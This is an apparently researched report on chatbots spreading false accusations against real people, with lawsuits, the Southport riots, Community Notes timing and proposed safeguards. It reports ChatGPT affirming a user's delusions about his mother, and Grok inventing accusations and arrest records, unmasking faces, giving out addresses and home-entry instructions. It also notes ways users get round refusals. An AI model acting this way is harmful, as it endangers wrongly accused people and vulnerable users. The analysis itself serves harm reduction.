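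Police say that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that he had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. The videos show the chatbot telling him that he wasn't mentally ill and affirming his suspicion that people were conspiring against him. ChatGPT also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents.

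Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot directed Soelberg's delusions at his mother and helped cause her death. The publicly available chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and did not address the merits of the claim. Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge allowed that case to continue in April 2026, ruling only that the two cases could run at the same time. No court has found that ChatGPT caused either death.

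Even less is established in the case of James Gates, a North Carolina man who sued OpenAI on 5 November 2026. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him* summarises the complaint. Gates alleges that the chatbot reinforced his wife's mistaken beliefs that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing, and later answered her questions about a poisonous plant. He had become violently ill, and months later found a handwritten note listing substances and doses. His wife was charged with attempted murder in 2025, but prosecutors dropped the charge in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. OpenAI replied that it had banned the user and given information to the police.

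There is no finding that anyone tried to kill Gates, or that ChatGPT influenced anyone who did. If his account is right, ChatGPT endorsed false accusations against him in private, but if it is wrong, the lawsuit exposes his wife to a public accusation that prosecutors could not support.

Accusations generated in a private chat can also reach other people. In a suit filed in April 2026, an anonymous woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false reports, in the style of a clinician, that described her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she argues in the complaint that he could not have produced such authoritative-looking documents so quickly without ChatGPT. The man was later arrested on charges that included assault with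 a deadly weapon.

Even a very small rate of violence among ChatGPT users with psychosis or mania would be enough for cases like Soelberg's to recur, because there may be so many of these users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to about 560,000 people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own method of detecting the signs, and the vast majority of people with these conditions never attack anyone. The victims may get no warning. Adams never used ChatGPT, and her estate's complaint describes "a danger she could not see".

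### Whether the mob would have found a name anyway

Sceptics can fairly object that angry people will find a culprit with or without a chatbot. Crowds did so in Boston and after the Southport stabbings, and the false posts about Hill almost certainly came before Grok's. The lynching in Acatlán was the tenth in Puebla that year, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, so mobs there evidently did not depend on one message. Banaji and Bhat conclude that people have overestimated the role of communications technology in the Indian violence and underestimated that of politicians, television and local conditions. Men with persecutory delusions killed family members long before chatbots existed.

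Vigilantism probably doesn't originate with AI, since an angry crowd may find a target without it. But AI may still increase the amount of vigilantism, because a mob without a target might lose interest before settling on somebody. Without an invented face, some of the people who threatened Steven Grove would probably have had nobody to threaten until reporters published the Minneapolis agent's real name the next afternoon. Whether the crowd would otherwise have picked someone else matters for deciding if AI increases the total harm, but it doesn't help the person who was accused.

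One could define AI's added share as the harm with the chatbot minus the harm without it, divided by the harm with it. If false accusations led to 200 threats and would have led to 160 without AI, the added share is 20 per cent. The share could be negative, since Grok sometimes tells users that a rumour is false, and some presumably believe it.

X could estimate this from its own records. Grok gave different users opposite answers about Michael Mallinson on the same day. If chance largely determined who got which answer, the company could compare how often people shared the accusation after a confirmation, a denial or no answer. Outside researchers could borrow Müller and Schwarz's idea and check whether false names spread more slowly while Grok is offline. A platform could also have its chatbot decline to discuss unnamed suspects with a random half of its users. That would be easier to defend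 ethically than assigning anyone to receive false names.

Sharing is only an indirect measure of harm, so researchers would also have to collect the threats. Police forces and victims hold the messages, and a researcher could count how many cite a chatbot's answer. That count would miss people who were persuaded by a chatbot but never mentioned it, and include some who would have sent threats anyway. For cases like Soelberg's, investigators need the complete conversations and some record of what the person believed before the conversations began.

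Killings will always be too rare for such comparisons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase between two equally large groups, a researcher would need about 430 events in one and 520 in the other. Threats probably reach those numbers, as Hill's case suggests, but messages about one victim are not independent, so the study would also need many victims.

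## Why corrections arrive late, and what official statements can do

A correction can stop people from sharing an accusation only if they see the correction before they share it. Most people who see a post see it within hours, and a correction usually takes longer to write, check and publish.

### How much of the audience is left

A post's half-life is the time it takes to collect half of its views. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets repeatedly over 11 hours and found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes. X's Community Notes take much longer to appear. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that posts received their first helpful note a median of 15.3 hours after they went up.

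If a post loses half of its remaining views in every half-life h, the share still to come after a delay d is:

share left = (1/2)^(d/h)

A delay of 15.3 hours is about 11.5 half-lives, so a post on course for a million views would get only about 330 of them after the note appeared.

This estimate is too pessimistic, because Pfeffer and colleagues sampled tweets at random and hardly anyone sees most tweets. Posts that attract notes spread for longer, taking 6.25 hours on average to collect half of their reposts, according to Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*.

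| Delay before the correction | Left, if the half-life is 79.5 minutes | Left, if the half-life is 6.25 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59% | 90% |
| 3 hours | 21% | 72% |
| 6 hours | 4% | 51% |
| 15.3 hours | 0.03% | 18% |

The 18 per cent fits earlier research summarised in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), which found that a note typically appears after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has happened. Engagement with real posts doesn't decline as regularly as the formula assumes, and a few posts regain attention days later.

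### What a note does once it appears

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts in spring 2023, of which 6,757 came to display a community note. They compared each of these with an average of posts whose proposed notes had not appeared, weighted to match its growth up to the time its note appeared. After that, a post with a note gained 46.1 per cent fewer reposts and 13.5 per cent fewer views than its comparison. Over the post's whole life, including the time before the note appeared, the reductions were only 11.6 and 5.5 per cent.

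Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that, when the note arrived, it could still influence about 25 per cent of reposts and 41 per cent of views. These averages mostly reflect the biggest posts, since the mean was nearly three million views. A note on a very popular accusation can therefore still reach many people, but most of them will see the accusation anyway.

Chuai and colleagues found a larger effect, a 62 per cent fall in reposts, by matching noted posts with similar posts without a displayed note. Much of the difference arises because their data ran until June 2024, and the effect grew from about 25 per cent in the programme's first month to about 70 per cent in the last month of their data. For the months that both teams studied, their estimates are close.

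Speed made the biggest difference. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's lifetime reposts by about a quarter, while notes that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1 per cent. Views of posts with these late notes grew 13.6 per cent faster after the note than they would have without it, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. A very late note could therefore show a falsely accused person's name to more people.

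Notes that raised concerns about altered media had some of the largest effects, which is encouraging for cases like the invented face in Minneapolis. But most false posts never get a note. Wack and Warren found 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check, and only 3.3 per cent of them had a displayed note. Notes can also disappear when later ratings go against them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes disappeared.

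### Whether AI-written notes close the gap

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI programs write Community Notes, which human volunteers still rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes displayed in June 2026. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86 per cent since AI programs began writing them.

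AI-written notes seem to be good. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months, and raters across the political spectrum judged its notes more helpful than human ones. Yet X displayed 13 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes on the same posts. The AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all writers over seven months, found the reverse, with 18.0 per cent of AI notes displayed and 8.9 per cent of human ones. That comparison may overstate how well the programs do, because they can choose posts where a note is likely to succeed.

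AI can reduce the time it takes to write a note, but not the time it takes to rate one. R Street found that AI-written and human-written notes both waited about six hours for a verdict. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) shows that ratings per note also fell by 35 per cent between late 2025 and early 2026. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. If an AI program wrote every such note instantly, the delay would fall from roughly 17.6 hours to 7.2. If reposts have a half-life of 6.25 hours, the share still to come when the note appeared would rise from about 14 to 45 per cent, so more than half would still happen before the correction.

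False accusations are also hard to correct because a note needs a source. X's AI note writer can decline to propose a note if it can't find adequate sources, and in the first hours after a killing there may be no page that clears the accused person. Both of its models are versions of Grok with access to posts on X, so they could find the same rumours that mislead the chatbot. Human raters would have to catch the mistake, but they know only what is public. Neither people nor programs can write a good correction until someone who knows the facts speaks publicly.

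### Why a corrected belief still does harm

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that paint and gas cylinders had been carelessly stored in a closet, then read a correction that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It was weaker when the correction offered arson as another explanation, probably because readers then had a new explanation to replace the old one.

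Experiments on whether corrections repair people's reputations have given mixed results. Emily Thorson (2016) found that a damaging claim about a political candidate lowered readers' opinion of the candidate even when they accepted an immediate correction, and called the leftover effect a "belief echo". Ullrich Ecker and Arya Rodricks (2020) found that allegations no longer influenced participants' reported impressions once they were retracted. A clear retraction may therefore work well for readers who see it and believe it. Neither experiment measured whether strangers who have an accused person's address would act on it.

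An accusation can also do harm without anyone asserting it. *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), by Daniel Wegner and three colleagues, reports experiments in which participants read a newspaper headline about someone they knew nothing about and then rated that person. Some headlines made an assertion, such as "Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia". Others turned the assertion into a question or a denial, or were neutral. Questions damaged the person's image almost as much as assertions. Denials did less damage but still left a worse impression than neutral headlines. When the researchers attributed the headlines to a less trustworthy newspaper, readers discounted the assertions much more than the questions.

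Wegner's participants had no other information about the people in the headlines, and strangers who read about a private person are in the same position. But the ratings were mild laboratory judgements, and the denial headlines were shown alone, so the result may not hold for people who already believe an accusation. It is most worrying for chatbot answers that call an accusation unconfirmed, because they work much like the question headline.

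A chatbot's apology is even less likely to undo the damage. If Grok names the wrong person in 50 threads and apologises in one, readers of the other 49 still see the accusation. Community Notes are unlikely to help, because Grok's answers are replies and notes rarely appear on replies. Of the 5,384 replies in Wack and Warren's data that users had asked Grok to check, only one had a displayed note. The company that runs the chatbot could search its records for every answer containing the name, correct each one, and notify the users who asked. Deleting the answers would stop new people from reading them, but earlier readers would not learn that the accusation was false.

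### Southport, 2024

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, stabbing 13 people and killing three girls. The police could not publish his name because he was under 18, but they said he was born in Cardiff.

Just before 5 p.m. a post on X gave an invented name, Ali-Al-Shakati, and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat in 2023. According to The Lead's *Southport riots, two-tier policing claims rejected and an information vacuum*, people retweeted the post several thousand times, and an hour later the claim appeared on Channel3Now, a website that imitated a news outlet. By the next afternoon, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, had counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name from over 18,000 accounts on X.

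Because the name belonged to nobody involved, the crowd had no individual to find and turned on people it associated with the invented man. On the evening of 30 July, rioters attacked a mosque in Southport and the police protecting it. Riots then spread across England and to Belfast. The Independent reported that crowds attacked mosques, libraries, community centres and housing for asylum seekers, and that some tried to burn hotels with people inside. Police made more than 1,500 arrests.

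Merseyside Police announced on 30 July that the information online was false, but could not yet give the attacker's real name. On 1 August a judge allowed the media to identify him as Axel Rudakubana. Some of the worst violence came two days later. By then many rioters were angry about immigration in general, and the correct name did not change that.

The chief constable, Serena Kennedy, later told MPs that she had wanted to announce on 31 July that the suspect was not Muslim, but that local prosecutors told her not to (Mureithi, *Police chief*, 2025). Prosecutors worry about contempt of court, the offence of publishing material that could seriously prejudice a trial. The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) criticised the disclosure rules for creating an information vacuum in which false claims spread. The MPs said they couldn't determine whether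 releasing more information would have prevented the riots.

That caution is justified, because Kennedy's announcement would have come a day after the attack on the mosque, and many people had ignored the fact that the suspect was born in Cardiff. An earlier statement about his religion might have done more, since it would have directly contradicted the rumour while the false name was still spreading.

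The police inspectorate's review, summarised in HMICFRS's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, found that forces were poorly prepared to deal with online content. It also traced the unrest to longer-standing causes, including deprivation and falling trust in the police. A separate public inquiry published its first report in April 2026. According to Yan (2026), in *UK Inquiry Into Southport Mass Stabbing Addresses Role of Tech Platforms*, the inquiry's criticism of X mostly concerned violent material the attacker had watched and the company's limited co-operation. The inquiry's second phase, due in 2027, will look more closely at social media.

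### The police guidance of August 2025

On 13 August 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council and the College of Policing issued interim guidance for forces in England and Wales. It encourages them to consider releasing a suspect's ethnicity and nationality when they charge someone in a high-profile or sensitive case, particularly if disclosure could reduce a risk to public safety or counter false claims. Each force still decides whether to release these details, while the Home Office decides whether to confirm a suspect's immigration status.

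Police forces had already begun to disclose suspects' ethnicity or nationality. In May 2025 a car drove into a crowd celebrating Liverpool's football title, and within hours Merseyside Police described the arrested man as white British. After the stabbings on a train near Huntingdon on 1 November 2025, British Transport Police described two arrested men the next morning as a black British national and a British national of Caribbean descent, both born in Britain. The guidance envisages waiting until suspects are charged, but the force released these details earlier. The description quickly contradicted speculation about migrants, but police released the second man without charge the same day. Had they named him, they would have linked an innocent man to a mass stabbing.

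The Runnymede Trust, a race equality charity, objected that the policy directs attention to suspects' ethnicity rather than to the violence. Disclosure calms a crowd only when the truth contradicts the rumour. If the suspect does belong to the group people are blaming, the announcement could increase the danger to others in that group.

When police disclose suspects' ethnicity only in some cases, people can also draw conclusions from the cases where they don't. Suppose that 80 of every 100 suspects belong to a majority group, and that police announce the ethnicity of 72 of them but only 10 of the other 20. Police would then withhold the ethnicity of 8 majority suspects and 10 minority suspects. A reader who noticed the pattern could conclude that a suspect whose ethnicity was withheld was more likely than not from a minority, although only a fifth of suspects are. A consistent rule would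 remove this clue, but it would also remove police discretion to withhold a fact that might start a riot.

The guidance does little for a wrongly named individual, because clearing one person requires a fact specific to that person. Hill had the same nationality as the police officer people were looking for, and Tripathi had the same nationality as many of the young men who resembled the Boston suspect.

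### What to say about someone wrongly named

A public denial that names the victim also spreads the name to people who had not seen the accusation, so whether it helps depends on how much of its audience already had. Suppose that correcting one person who has seen the accusation does k times as much good as introducing the name to one new person does harm. Naming the victim then does more good than harm if the share of the audience that had already seen the accusation is greater than 1/(k + 1), which is about 5 per cent if k is 20. With that value of k, a police press release that reaches 100,000 people would do more harm than good if only 500 of them had seen the accusation, but far more good than harm if half of them had.

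| Response | What it achieves | What it costs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person and clear them | Directly contradicts the rumour, and search engines and chatbots can find it | Some people hear the name for the first time | The rumour is widespread and the person agrees |
| Reject the names in circulation without repeating them | Can clear several people at once | Readers searching for one name may not find it | Every circulating name is wrong |
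| Say nothing publicly | Gives the rumour no new audience | Leaves the rumour as the only account | Few people have seen it, and the authority can contact the platform privately |

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) found little sign that corrections led people who had never heard a false claim to believe it. But they tested general claims, not accusations against private individuals, so Wegner's finding about denials is still some reason for caution when few people have heard a rumour.

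A denial can also be aimed at people who have already seen the accusation. An employer or police force could publish a page that names the person and clears them, without a press release or a headline that repeats the charge. Most people who search for a little-known private person during a scandal have probably seen the accusation, so nearly everyone who finds the page would need the correction. The page would also give note writers a source to cite and chatbots accurate information to retrieve.

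A general denial works only if it covers every name. "None of the names now circulating is correct" clears everyone, whereas Hampshire police's warning about false names left readers to guess which ones were false. A police force can't truthfully reject every name once the right one is circulating. If it issues such a statement on Monday, then withholds it on Tuesday after new names appear, it reveals that one of the new names is right. Forces that want to protect an officer's identity may therefore have to clear innocent people one by one, though some readers will try to work out who is missing from the list.

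The denial should rest on a fact that can't change. For a killing in December 2025, "She left the force in April 2024" settles whether she was a serving officer at the time. "He is not a suspect" is weaker because it may be true only until the police learn more, and a suspicious reader knows that. Johnson and Seifert's experiment also suggests explaining how the mistake arose, for example that the photograph came from an article about a bravery award, so that readers have another explanation for the picture to replace the false one. Naming the real culprit would give a more complete explanation, but it may prejudice a trial or send the crowd to another address.

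The accused person should normally decide whether the statement includes their name, since they bear the consequences. Some will prefer to wait for the rumour to fade, and others, like Hill, will ask for the fullest possible denial. If they can't be reached, the authority has to decide, based on the size of the rumour and any threats.

An official denial may not convince people who think the authority is protecting its own. Many of those sharing Hill's photograph were angry at the police, and a police denial without evidence might have looked like part of a cover-up. Evidence that readers can check themselves, such as a link to the award article, is more useful in such cases, and an independent fact-checker can publish it alongside the police.

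## Which design choices reduce the danger

Corrections usually arrive after most people have seen the accusation, so the best protection is to keep the system from naming the wrong person. Developers can also limit how far a wrong name spreads, stop the system from adding an address to it, and withdraw it afterwards. Researchers have tested hardly any of these measures on accusations against real people, and much of the evidence comes from related subjects such as medical questions and election rumours.

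### Declining to name a suspect

A chatbot can invent an accusation, confuse two people or repeat a rumour it retrieved. All three errors do harm by putting a name in the answer, so withholding the name when there is no adequate source protects people from all of them. The chatbot can reply that no reliable source has identified the culprit. Deciding which sources are adequate is difficult, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked on that problem for about 20 years.

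In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote on Wikipedia that John Seigenthaler, an American journalist, had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim was a joke, and it stayed up for about four months. Edit History's *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?* traces the site's rules on living people to this incident.

Under Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, editors must presume an accused person innocent until a court convicts them. If the person is not a public figure, editors "must seriously consider not including" any suggestion of a crime. They may cite a blog or social media post only for claims about its author, and a tabloid alone is not enough. They should remove a badly sourced claim immediately, without discussion, and whoever wants to restore it has to justify it.

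A chatbot that followed these rules would not have named Christi Hill or Michael Mallinson, because the accusations against them rested on posts by strangers. The policy also covers circular reporting, in which a publication copies Wikipedia and an editor then cites that publication to support the Wikipedia article. A chatbot has the same problem when it retrieves posts that quote its own replies.

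Editors have kept to the rule in heated arguments. By the time Edit History wrote about the article on the killing of Renee Good, 207 accounts had made 1,020 edits to it. Its title had changed twice but did not call her death a murder, because no court had convicted anyone. The rule protected the immigration officer who shot her. It also protected Luigi Mangione, whose article described him as "accused of killing" an insurance executive.

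Nobody has measured how many false accusations Wikipedia's policy prevents, and the comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Each Wikipedia article has one current version that anyone can check and correct, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Wikipedia's editors also have time to argue, and they exchanged 584 comments before renaming "Killing of Charlie Kirk" to "Assassination of Charlie Kirk". Still, if thousands of editors can apply a written standard of evidence, it is clear enough to build into a product.

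A rule about sources should accept independent reporting as well as official statements, provided that the journalists explain how they know. New York police circulated the photograph of an innocent 15-year-old, and a rule that accepted only official statements would have repeated their mistake. It would also have let the US Department of Homeland Security block the naming of the officer in Minneapolis, whose name the department refused to confirm after reporters had found it in court records. A report from a single news organisation is weaker support, since the Australian network Seven wrongly named Benjamin Cohen on air after he had been trending on X. Imitation news sites could also get past the rule. A list of trusted outlets would block many of them, but it would also exclude good small outlets.

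Users can also get round a chatbot's refusal to name a suspect by asking it what people on X are saying or to rank several suspects. The answer might be literally true and still spread the name, so the rule has to cover reported rumours as well as direct claims.

A chatbot should still be able to clear someone. A user who asked whether Hill was in the footage needed to learn that she had left the force in April 2024. But a chatbot that clears every wrong name reveals the right one by elimination, as a police force would. It can reduce this risk by clearing people only when it can cite a published fact and giving the same refusal for every other name.

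### A stricter rule for breaking news

A chatbot could apply a higher standard for naming people while an event is new and the only available names are guesses. If reposts have a half-life of 6.25 hours, about 93 per cent of them happen within 24 hours, so a one-day hold on names would keep the chatbot from adding to most of the spread.

A hold of a fixed length would often be wrong, though. Dzhokhar Tsarnaev was named about 11 hours after the tweet that compared Sunil Tripathi with the Boston suspect, but in Southport the public waited three days for the attacker's real name. The footage of Henry Nowak's arrest came out six months after his death, so a hold that started at the time of the crime would have ended long before anyone accused Hill. It would be better to start the hold when questions about an unnamed person suddenly increase, and end it when an official source or independent reporting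 names the person.

The evidence for this control is indirect because it comes from the timing of past cases. Ordinary users would lose little, since a reliable answer is seldom available during those hours. When police publish a name to get help finding a dangerous person, the chatbot could pass on the appeal with the police telephone number. The control depends on the system recognising that an event is new, and a user could disguise a question about it as one about an old case.

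### Faces and shared names

Of the controls discussed here, refusing to name people from their faces or to "unmask" them has the strongest case. Cooper and Farid found the faces generated by unmasking unreliable for identification. An image tool can refuse requests to reveal a real person's hidden face, and a chatbot can describe a photograph without naming anyone in it. For genuine photographs, Wikipedia has a useful rule that an editor who adds a mugshot must cite a top-quality source linking that photograph to the specific incident.

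Refusing to identify or reconstruct faces would also block some legitimate uses, such as telling a blind user which friend is in a picture or restoring a family's damaged portrait. Developers could allow both when the user supplies named photographs of the people concerned. Anyone determined to unmask a stranger can use a downloadable image generator, so refusals mostly raise the effort required. That extra effort matters when a crowd has already gathered in a thread where it can summon the tool, as in Minneapolis. Where a tool does fill in a face, a visible label across the invented part would still appear in screenshots, and readers could see it without a particular company's software.

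Shared names need a different check, such as matching the birth year and town. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) mentions a lawsuit in which a chatbot had attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to a technology expert with the same name. Suppose 50 people share a name and one of them has a conviction. The odds that a user is asking about the convicted person are 1 to 49, a probability of 2 per cent. If the birth year also matches, and one in 60 of the others would match by chance, the odds rise to 60 to 49, or about 55 per cent. If the town matches as well, and one in 200 would match by chance, they rise to 12,000 to 49, or 99.6 per cent.

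A name plus one other detail may identify the right person little more than half the time, while a name plus two independent details can be enough. The system should reject a match if any detail contradicts it, such as a different profession or a home in another province. Under this rule, Google's AI Overview would have had to omit the convictions from its summary of Ashley MacIsaac. The system would also omit some true records, because news reports don't always give an age or a town.

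### Where the answer appears

When Grok answers in a public thread, it adds a post that other users can share or cite. Answering accusations against private people by private message would avoid adding that post, which would lower the sharing ratio or leave it unchanged. The size of any drop is unknown, because the median public reply gets only 44 views but a reply under a viral post may get far more.

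The victim can't see a private answer, which is a serious drawback. Hill knew that Grok was naming her because it did so in public. Arve Hjalmar Holmen discovered what ChatGPT was producing about him only because he asked. Private replies would also hide the cases where Grok correctly calls a rumour false. As a reasonable compromise, the chatbot could state publicly that it doesn't identify suspects, and publicly deny a rumour when it can cite a published fact. Users can still screenshot private answers, so keeping answers private works best alongside abstention.

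### Caveats that survive a screenshot

Chatbot developers can have the chatbot express doubt in the same sentence as the accusation. A warning at the bottom of the screen disappears when someone crops the picture. Readers then take a statement without any sign of doubt as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Similarly, a Wikipedia category such as "Criminals" has no room for a qualification, so editors may apply it only to people whom a court has convicted and whose convictions stand.

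In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether wording that expresses doubt changes what people do. They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on exactly half the questions. In two groups, half of its answers expressed uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). All participants could look things up.

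| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without caveats | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person caveats | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal caveats | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person caveats made a statistically significant difference compared with no caveats, and neither first-person nor impersonal caveats fully offset the effect of wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without caveats got 33.0 per cent of questions right, while people who never saw its answers got 64.7 per cent right. In the first-person group, people got 52.0 per cent right when the wrong answer carried a caveat and 43.6 per cent when it didn't. The researchers placed the caveats at random, so a system that added them mainly to its wrong answers might do better. First-person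 caveats also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment with trivia questions that measured reliance rates for many phrases. The rate was 4 per cent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 100 per cent for "I know it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

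Labels and links outside the sentence seem to help less. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different indicators of confidence and sources. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. For accusations, the initial effect may be what matters, because most readers never learn the truth about a stranger. In interviews, some people took "confidence" to mean the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it showed how closely the answer followed its source. A high confidence label on an accurately summarised rumour could therefore lead some readers to think the rumour is probably true.

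*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people in which supporting explanations made participants rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Adding sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. An invented arrest history, like the one Grok produced for the Idaho gunman, probably increases reliance much as an explanation does.

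None of these experiments involved accusations. "I'm not sure, but it may have been Hill" is more honest than a flat claim, but it still names her, and a stranger could search for her. Caveats are most useful when the user has already supplied the name. The answer can then begin with the doubt, as in "Anonymous posts accuse her, and no police statement supports them", so that cropping out the second half doesn't leave an unqualified accusation.

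### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp introduced forwarding limits under pressure from governments over rumours and misinformation. It cut the number of people or groups to which a user could forward a message from 256 to 20, and then to five. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested the limits in a simulation. They joined 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and mapped which groups had members in common. Simulated users then received a message through their groups and passed it on with a probability the researchers set, to no more groups than the limit allowed.

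The limits slowed a message about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256, but they didn't stop a highly viral message from reaching nearly everyone. This was partly because messages never expire in the basic version of the model, so a limit can only delay them. When messages did expire, one that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users with the limit at five. Most real images had shorter lives, and 80 per cent lasted no more than two days.

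Slowing an accusation down helps if a correction is coming. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, about 18 per cent of an accusation's reposts are still to come when a typical community note appears. A limit that made the half-life ten times longer would raise that share to about 84 per cent. Real posts wouldn't slow down so uniformly, and the simulation covered only public groups. WhatsApp has since reported that the number of messages already forwarded many times fell by 70 per cent after it restricted them to one chat at a time in 2020.

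Forwarding limits do much less against a local rumour. A message forwarded to five groups of 256 people can reach 1,280 readers, more than enough to form a crowd in a small town, and in Acatlán a loudspeaker and the town hall's bells also helped mobilise people. Users can get round a limit by copying the text into a new message. Limits also slow true warnings, including appeals for missing children.

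The researchers suggest a more precise approach, in which the platform disables forwarding for one harmful item while few people have shared it. They tracked copies of images with perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures the same fingerprint. A platform could use it to find reposts of a screenshot or an invented face, though someone first has to establish that the item is false. Encryption makes this much harder because the company can't see what it would be blocking.

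### Refusing to add an address

A wrongly accused person is in much more danger once strangers know their address. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) forbids them to give out anyone's private details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". A chatbot may give the telephone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. In one example, a user wants the home addresses and other details of everyone at a company. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model explains how to collect names from professional networking sites, guess email addresses and look up homes on a city's property map. This matters because the user could follow those directions to the same information even if the model refused to provide it.

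The rule has a gap because OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that the user has pasted in, on the grounds that the user already has it. This reasoning is sound when someone wants to understand a message they have received, but weaker when someone wants to translate a post containing an accused person's address, because the translation can reach a new audience. False posts about Hill circulated in several languages.

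Developers can also remove personal details before training. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a family of openly published Swiss language models, filtered personal information out of the training text and used a method that discourages word-for-word memorising. These measures don't affect addresses that a model finds by searching the web.

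AI systems can refuse to give out home addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined the kind of request that Grok answered in Dupré's test, although ChatGPT later gave a journalist his own address. Nobody has shown that refusals reduce attacks, and people can still buy addresses from data brokers. They can also split a request into harmless-looking steps, asking first for the town and then for the street, so the system has to judge the whole conversation. Refusals cause a small inconvenience, mainly to people with honest reasons to trace someone, such as serving court papers. Systems should also refuse to give instructions for entering a person's home, which Grok gave in the Stancil case.

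### Taking back a wrong answer

A recall tool would let a company correct or delete every copy of a wrong answer and notify the users who received it. Because only those users would get the notice, it would avoid most of the risk of spreading the accused person's name further. A police denial, by contrast, tells some people about an accusation they had not heard.

A recall would miss anyone who saw the claim second-hand. If 50 public replies have 44 views each, a recall can correct at most 2,200 readers, while a single screenshot may reach a million. Companies would also have to keep conversations long enough to search them, which would reduce privacy for users who want their chats deleted.

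Deleting old answers does not stop the model from producing new ones. Microsoft removed the accusations against Martin Bernklau, but they reappeared within days. Binns and Edwards think that OpenAI would struggle to guarantee that an offending statement never recurs, and that filters based on names would probably fail. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood. Such a filter blocks answers about everyone with the same name, and a misspelling may defeat it. A filter that blocks only text linking the person to the false allegation would be narrower, but harder to build.

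Corrections can't begin until somebody reports the error. Wikipedia has a public noticeboard for problems with articles about living people, and its rule of removing badly sourced claims first and discussing them afterwards suits accusations. Chatbot companies could offer a form that anyone named in an answer can use without an account, and have a person suspend the accusation within an hour while they investigate. If reposts have a half-life of 6.25 hours, about 90 per cent of them would still be to come after that hour.

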